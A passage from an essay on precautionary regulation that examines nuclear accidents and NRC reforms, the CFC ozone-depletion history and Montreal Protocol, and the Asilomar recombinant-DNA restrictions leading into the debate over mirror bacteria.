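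In its *Official Report* (2012), the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident "manmade" and wrote that regulators had come to serve the industry they were meant to oversee. In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because the real tsunami was much larger than the predicted one and came from a wider front, so it would probably have overtopped a wall built to the estimate. The majority considered only a wall, but watertight doors or a generator on the hill behind the plant would have cost far less and would not have depended on predicting the tsunami's height correctly.

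Radiation from Fukushima has killed few people if any, and Japan's government has attributed one death from cancer to it. More than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, many of them elderly patients moved in haste. Some of the evacuation was surely necessary, but evacuating as a precaution was more dangerous than the radiation for many of the oldest residents.

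### How often accidents happen

Power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five cores have melted badly: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, or one accident per 7,000 years if Fukushima's three count as one accident. Rasmussen's team had estimated one meltdown per 20,000 years of operation for American plants.

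In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette used many more events, statistically analysing 216 nuclear incidents and accidents ranked by cost. Accidents costing more than 20 million dollars became much rarer after Chernobyl, falling to about three per thousand reactor-years, or just over one a year worldwide. The cost of a typical accident also fell by a factor of about three and a half after Three Mile Island. But the very largest accidents stood out far more from the rest. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events for which the study had cost figures.

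They described the later costs with a formula called a Pareto distribution:

P(cost > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest cost counted and α was between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.55, about one accident in 45 costs at least a thousand times the minimum. If it were 2, the figure would be one in a million. When α is below 1, the average never settles down, because sooner or later a single new accident outweighs all the earlier ones. Wheatley and his colleagues gave even odds of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, unless the changes made after 2011 had reduced the risk.

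Two events largely determine those odds, and the cost of each depends on political choices, such as how many people to evacuate and for how long. The pattern still casts some doubt on the argument that small harms protect a society against large ones. The industry learned from its frequent small accidents and had fewer of them, but it did not show that it had made the rare, enormous ones less costly.

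### What regulation cost, and what doing without reactors cost

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply for reactors begun from about 1967 onward, more than a decade before Three Mile Island, and rose again for those still under construction when the accident happened. In South Korea, where one company built the same few designs repeatedly, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs come from a country's policies and are not inherent in the technology.

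Two groups of critics replied the next year. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose a plant costs 4 billion dollars, spent evenly over the construction period, and its owner borrows at 8 percent. The final bill is about 4.9 billion dollars if the work takes five years and 6.6 billion if it takes twelve. The overnight cost is the same in both cases, so it leaves out the cost of delay, which people usually blame on regulators. Alexander Gilbert and his co-authors, who included Sovacool and Andy Stirling, a defender of precaution, similarly objected that the study neglected overruns and financial risk. Both groups also doubted the South Korean figures, which nobody outside the industry had audited.

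Nobody knows exactly how much of the American cost increase came from safety rules. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as engineering and supervision, not from the reactor's hardware. Some of that work was redesigning half-built plants to meet new rules. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Workers on recent projects were also much less productive than the builders had expected.

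A society that does without nuclear power usually burns more coal or gas, and the resulting air pollution kills people. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would have supplied nearly all of that energy instead.

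Germany provides a better test. It closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and it put the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 of these deaths a year. At that rate, the closures would kill as many people in four years as the UN agencies expected Chernobyl to kill among the most exposed.

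The study assumes that Germany would have built its new wind and solar plants even without the nuclear closures. If the promise to abandon nuclear power helped win votes for those plants, the net cost of the closures would be lower. But the closures would then be a concession made to win support for wind and solar, not a gain in safety.

Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people in 21 cities to use less heating, which caused about 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014.

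### Losing the public

In July 1977, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, according to polls by CBS News and the New York Times. Approval fell to 46 percent in April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 34 percent after Chernobyl. Companies had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, so the Three Mile Island accident was not the only reason construction stopped.

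Opposition did stop one finished plant, Shoreham on Long Island. Officials had improvised for a week during the Three Mile Island accident, so the NRC sensibly began requiring an emergency plan for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in emergency planning for the new plant. Shoreham's owner had spent more than 5 billion dollars on it, but agreed in 1989 to close it. The company had never sold electricity from the plant at full power, and its customers paid most of the cost.

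Nuclear power lost public support through the accident at Three Mile Island, which hurt almost nobody, while coal kept its support despite killing thousands of people every year. Sunstein would blame people's habit of looking at one hazard at a time. People near the plant also had a more specific reason for distrust. After years of assurances that such an accident was practically impossible, the company and the government gave them contradictory accounts for days.

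### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. The act required the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering the harm done by its caution, and that other sources of energy carry risks too. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

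The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, at most one year to decide on extending the life of an old one, and 18 months to rewrite its rules. Trump also wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Joe Dominguez, whose company Constellation plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, complained at the signing that regulators asked "silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*).

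Some of the changes suit people on both sides of the argument about precaution. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new way to license reactors of any type. Applicants have to assess the probabilities of accidents in their own design instead of meeting rules written for older, water-cooled plants. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that risk assessment, which used to play a supporting role in decisions about safety equipment and emergency plans, is now central to them. This suits new designs, but it relies heavily on calculation for the reactors with the least operating experience to check it against.

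The hardest scientific dispute is about small doses of radiation. The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. By a common estimate, if a million people each received one millisievert, the yearly limit for the public, about 50 of them would die of cancer as a result. About 200,000 would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 50. Trump wrote that the model lacks a sound scientific basis. In 2021, the NRC had rejected three petitions that made the same argument, and a 2023 study of 310,000 nuclear workers, led by David Richardson, found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at low levels. Most of the workers had received total doses well above one millisievert, so the evidence on the smallest doses remains indirect.

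In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the rule that plants must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on this model. The maximum doses would stay the same, and plants would have to do more as workers' exposure approached them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). If the model is right, doses that rise towards the limit will cause delayed harm that is impossible to trace, whereas if it is wrong, plants have spent fifty years paying for reductions in exposure that prevented no harm.

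Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials said in March that they would meet Executive Order 14300's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, they did not expect to finish the rules on radiation and reactor licensing until February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

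In October the NRC approved a rule that lets companies applying for commercial reactor licences reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the military. Some critics feared that this would bypass independent civilian review, since some of those departments' data might be classified. The NRC requires applicants to show how the earlier approval meets its own rules and to account for any change in design or site. It also promised to keep reviewing every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a rule of 3 November that set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence.

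Two weeks later the NRC moved to narrow the work of its safeguards committee, which Congress had protected after the AEC ignored the committee's doubts about Fermi 1. Unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" questions. It will no longer automatically review licence renewals, and it will lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The change is expected to save about 390,000 dollars a year, which is very little given that the agency's worst mistakes have come from missing warnings.

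Trump's order also made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, which partly undoes the separation of 1974. A regulator can still do its job while considering benefits as well as risks. The FDA has always had to consider patients who need a drug as well as those it might injure, but it does not have a target for the number of drugs on sale.

### What precaution bought

The containment building is the best evidence in this history for acting before a harm appears. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from Three Mile Island, compared with roughly 50 million from Chernobyl, which had no comparable building. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of containment, since a Western containment building might not have survived Chernobyl's explosion. Even so, American officials had insisted on containment two decades before a commercial plant needed it, based largely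 on calculations.

The calculations were much less useful for predicting how an accident would begin. Planners had prepared for a burst pipe, but the operators at Three Mile Island faced a small leak and a misleading gauge. As Wildavsky would expect, operating experience revealed this danger, in an incident at Davis-Besse that hurt no one. He also asked in 1979 whether other sources of energy were any safer, and coal clearly is not. That supports building reactors, but it doesn't justify building them without containment or leaving Dunn's memo unanswered.

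The new policy may bring nuclear power closer to what Wildavsky and Collingridge wanted, with many smaller reactors of different types, each holding less fuel and leaving its owners with less to lose if they change course. More reactors will also produce more unusual events, and someone will have to recognise any that warn of a serious accident, as the one at Davis-Besse did. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving the agency were its "very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

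## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a harm that appeared decades after the cause

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, went on sale in the 1930s, but nobody observed the damage they were doing to the atmosphere until the 1980s. The operators at Davis-Besse, by contrast, found their stuck valve in about twenty minutes. Waiting for visible harm before acting would have been a very bad way to handle CFCs, yet governments agreed to give them up altogether only after a visible shock.

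### Why CFCs looked safe

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous. Methyl chloride was especially dangerous in a home because it has hardly any smell. *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators* (Kegel, McNally and Pope, 1929) described 29 poisonings in Chicago, ten of them fatal. General Motors, which owned the Frigidaire brand, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. In 1930 he demonstrated one to a meeting of chemists by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

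The demonstration fairly showed that the gas was not flammable or poisonous to people. Nobody in 1930 had reason to test a refrigerant for its effect on the air twenty kilometres up. A regulator with the modern FDA's powers would probably have approved the gas, and so would a regulator applying the Wingspread statement, unless it demanded proof that no harm could ever occur.

Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and used them to clean circuit boards. A leaking refrigerator no longer hurt anyone, so there were no small accidents for engineers to investigate. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica. He and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard".

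### How the gases destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere above the weather, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026).

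CFCs reach this layer because they are so stable. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains, they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. Eventually air currents carry them above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

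The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a harmless compound.

A simple calculation shows why delay is so costly. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average, so about 1 percent of the amount in the air breaks down each year. Suppose emissions have long grown at a rate *g* of 3 percent a year. The amount in the air is then

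emissions per year / (*g* + 1/lifetime) = emissions per year / (0.03 + 0.01)

or 25 years' worth of current emissions. Only 1 percent of that breaks down each year, which offsets a quarter of what people release. Emissions would have to fall by 75 percent just to stop the amount from rising. If governments merely froze emissions, it would eventually quadruple.

If the world stops all emissions ten years late, the amount of these chemicals in the air will have grown by about a third, and it will take some 30 years to fall back to its level at the start of the decade. A ten-year delay therefore postpones recovery by about 40 years. Skin cancer often appears decades after the exposure that caused it, which adds a further lag.

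### A prediction and a ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, read about Lovelock's measurements and worked out where the gas would end up, using laboratory chemistry and what was known about the upper atmosphere. They published their answer in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), before anyone had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. Two years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 percent.

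In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger public health. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. The ban was a good example of weak precaution, because the possible harm was serious and the remedy was cheap. Companies could switch to pump sprays or to propellants such as butane, and many customers had already stopped buying the old cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while the European Community settled for a 30 percent cut in aerosol use.

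DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, objected that the case against them rested on a computer model and that nobody had measured any damage. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit CFCs in refrigeration and other uses, producers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose the limits. They argued that American cuts would impose definite costs for a hypothetical benefit and shift business to foreign competitors.

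The science gave the industry some support. As chemists revised their measurements of reaction rates, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Anyone who followed the official estimates had reason to think the danger was shrinking. The weak part of the industry's case was its demand for measured damage, because by the time anyone could measure it, decades more would be unavoidable.

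### The hole that no model predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica* that the October average at Halley had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. NASA's satellites showed the loss covered the whole continent. The lowest satellite reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

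The satellites had recorded the decline before Farman's team published, but NASA's software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors. This meant the scientists took longer to recognise what the data showed, although they did not throw it away, contrary to what people often claim.

The models had failed to predict the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine compounds that don't harm ozone react on the surface of the cloud particles and turn into forms that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of each year's hole partly to the vortex's strength.

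Molina and Rowland had therefore identified the cause correctly but had not foreseen where, when or how fast it would do the most damage. Their theory still helped, because researchers who already suspected chlorine knew what to look for. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the cloud reactions caused the hole. In August and September 1987 researchers flew instruments into it and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. Explaining the hole took a little over two years, whereas steamboat boilers had exploded for twenty years before anyone properly explained why.

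### A treaty designed for revision

Governments had signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before Farman's team published its findings. The convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, according to a World Meteorological Organization statement (WMO, 2025), but set no limits on CFCs. Limits came with the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, in which richer countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the century. By the calculation above, that cut would have slowed the build-up of CFC-12 but not stopped it.

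The most useful part of the treaty was its procedure for revising controls. Panels of experts had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Based on their findings, a two-thirds majority could tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, provided that the countries in favor accounted for at least half of total consumption. The change then bound every member without new ratification, though adding a chemical to the list still required it.

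In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, with a fund to help them pay for the change.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole produced the treaty. When the delegates met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators relied on older predictions of gradual global loss. The treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures". Benedick is a good witness on what the delegates discussed, but he could hardly tell how much the satellite pictures had affected the politicians who gave them their instructions. The hole's influence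 is much clearer in the complete phase-out, which governments agreed to after the flights had confirmed that CFCs were the cause.

Cost mattered too. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein cites government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars, while cutting CFCs would bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits even if it acted alone. Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from preventing future cancers.

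Substitutes helped to lower the cost of regulation, and the prospect of regulation gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. DuPont looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would pay more for a different refrigerant. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

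### The world without the treaty

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) used a model linking the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds to simulate what would happen if production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year with no controls. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone there fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

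This result assumes that people never responded, which is harsher than assuming they responded late. They would surely have noticed a loss of 17 percent and acted. But the collapse over the tropics shows that damage need not grow in proportion to use, although the models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does. A society that had watched ozone fall slowly for decades could easily have expected it to keep falling slowly.

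### Recovery, and what still needs correcting

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole. It also cites the official scientific assessment of 2022, which projected that if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November 2026 NASA estimated that the Antarctic would recover later, in the 2070s. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

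Even if the earlier date is right, the ozone layer over Antarctica will not recover until about eighty years after the treaty was signed. The damage can be undone, but people who were adults at the signing are unlikely to live to see the recovery.

The weather makes the ozone layer's recovery hard to judge from any single year. The hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. NOAA quotes Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with chemicals at their 2000 peak. Separating the treaty's effect from the weather's took decades of measurements, and researchers were still refining the statistical case in 2025. That year, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern of recovery that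 falling chemical levels should produce, in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*.

Some of the treaty's original assumptions were also wrong. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that continuing emissions are slowing recovery. These chemicals and space debris could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Many CFC substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce those as well.

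Correcting such mistakes depends on measuring the air, because countries do not always know or report what their factories release. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. When the parties met again in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the arrangements.

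### Acting on a theory and waiting for a shock

The case for acting early on CFCs is very strong. World production of the two main CFCs stopped growing after 1974, partly because of the spray-can bans and partly because of a recession. If it had grown by even 5 percent a year, it would have been 80 percent higher by 1986. Learning by doing could not have provided this head start, because people learned nothing about ozone by using more CFCs. The knowledge came from research, as in the economic models of learning by waiting, and Molina and Rowland supplied it eleven years before the ozone hole was first reported.

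But acting on their theory alone, governments took only an inexpensive precaution, giving up the uses they could easily do without. After the spray-can ban, many Americans assumed the problem was solved, and governments did little about refrigerators, foams and solvents, where substitutes were harder to find. They gave up these uses after people had seen the ozone hole and companies had begun to develop replacements. Wildavsky could also fairly point out that nobody in 1987 could have written the final rules, and that the parties kept improving the rules for decades as they learned.

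The discovery of the ozone hole led to action quickly because chemists already had a theory to test, the Halley station had a thirty-year record of ozone measurements, and diplomats had a convention to build on. If the hole had appeared in 1960, no one would have known the cause. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that the world had come close to something worse. Bromine destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine. If the industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would probably have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

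## Genetic engineering and mirror bacteria: restriction before any harm

In 1974, biologists halted some of their own experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which they had just learned to make by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They only suspected a danger, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs could name the reactions that would destroy ozone. Nobody had fallen ill from the experiments, and the likelihood that anyone would was unknown.

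### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, called him to object that escaped bacteria might spread tumour genes among people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen published a much easier way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many other laboratories could soon do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

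In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the request to hold off.

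The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast and argued for three days about risks that none of them could estimate. On the last evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory made people ill, which seems to have helped the biologists agree.

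The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most of the research resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. As a biological barrier, the geneticist Sydney Brenner argued that researchers should use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would not matter. The participants wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

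### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

NIH's guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that needed chemicals missing from the human gut and died on contact with bile. Breeding it took him much longer than people at Asilomar had expected. NIH also banned a few kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment.

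That summer Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing and asked the scientists whether they could guarantee there was no risk, and they could not. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA.

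The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with additions such as monitoring whether bacteria were escaping from laboratories or surviving in workers. In February the council made this law through an ordinance that covered everyone in the city, whereas NIH could bind only the researchers it funded. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so local regulation did not drive the industry away.

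### How the rules came to be relaxed

Several lines of evidence indicated that the danger was small. Volunteers who swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, cleared it from their bodies within days. Specialists in gut infections who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. The same year, biologists discovered that extra DNA interrupts most animal genes and that bacteria cannot remove it. Bacteria carrying random pieces of animal DNA would therefore seldom make a working animal protein.

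In the most direct test, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory. If recombinant bacteria could spread a virus, this experiment was likely to reveal it. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Critics pointed out that some of the injected preparations infected mice, though far less readily than the virus itself.

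NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978, and in 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment. By the early 1980s it had exempted many experiments and replaced most of its bans with a requirement for review. In 1987 a company sprayed modified bacteria on a strawberry field in California, a kind of release that NIH had banned in 1976.

### Why the precaution was cheap to reverse

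Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, and the early restrictions on genetic engineering fit that description. Only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most of them depended on a single funder, which could change its rules without asking Congress. Several members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research, but none passed. If one had, Congress might have had to pass a new law each time the rules were relaxed. No company yet had a large genetic engineering business to defend, as DuPont had with CFCs.

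The halt was also temporary from the start, with a meeting already scheduled, and it covered only a few kinds of experiment. The graded rules that replaced it let researchers do the safer experiments, and NIH could loosen the rules for one kind of work without revising the rest. Above all, researchers could test whether the fear was justified. The polyoma test exposed mice in a sealed building to a virus that was already common in mice, so even a bad result would have done little harm.

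The delay still hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which the rules allowed only in a P4 laboratory. The team flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, but ended up with rat DNA because of contamination. Researchers working with the company Genentech succeeded that year with a gene they had built chemically, which the guidelines did not cover. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the whole episode was a mistake.

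### What the critics of Asilomar objected to

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had made public policy in private. The Asilomar organisers had invited a few lawyers and journalists, but nobody to speak for laboratory technicians or people living nearby. The Cambridge board later showed that ordinary residents could learn enough about the subject to reach a sensible decision. NIH added more members from outside science to its advisory committee in 1978.

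The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that participants could agree about laboratory safety. This made agreement easier but left out the serious danger that someone would cause an outbreak on purpose, which containment rules do not prevent. The Soviet Union was then starting a large secret weapons programme that used the new methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

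The result is also hard to judge. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the meeting's wider implications remain controversial. Nobody is known to have been harmed, as the meeting's defenders can point out, but if the strict laboratories let nothing out, that would be true whether the bacteria were deadly or harmless. The record since 1980 is more informative, because thousands of laboratories have used K-12 on ordinary benches without causing a known outbreak. This is good evidence that those experiments never needed sealed rooms, but nobody had it in 1974, and we can infer little from it about the experiments that stayed under tight control.

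### Why mirror bacteria might escape natural defences

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Like a pair of gloves, the two forms have the same parts but cannot replace each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

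Some people once expected mirror life to be safe because of this mismatch. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it could be a self-contained system that would neither affect other life nor catch its infections. Other scientists had already warned in 1992 that ordinary life would be unable to attack mirror organisms (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The US National Science Foundation still gave 4 million dollars in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells.

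In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create mirror life, which he and several of the others had hoped to do. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) begins with the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and so might not recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.

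Bacteria get through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut all the time, and a healthy body kills them. If it could not kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until the person died. They would not need special adaptations to humans, so the same bacteria might infect many kinds of animal and plant. Outside the body, viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food than other bacteria, but they could use nutrients that have no handedness, and having few predators might more than make up for the shortage.

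Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain, but they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They say most of them were sceptical at first.

### Why containment would not be enough

Adamala and colleagues do not discuss a trial release, but their reasoning would rule one out. They reject both of the barriers used after Asilomar. Sealed laboratories have accidents fairly regularly, through human error or broken equipment, and deliberately weakened bacteria could evolve to overcome their weakness.

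The 1976 standard allowed a safeguard to fail in one cell in 100 million. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could survive. That was tolerable for K-12, whose survivors were weak and had plenty of natural enemies. A second, equally good and wholly independent safeguard would reduce the expected number to one in 10,000 litres. Even that is a lot to accept if a single survivor could start a population that nothing controls. The figure also holds only if nobody makes a mistake that disables both safeguards.

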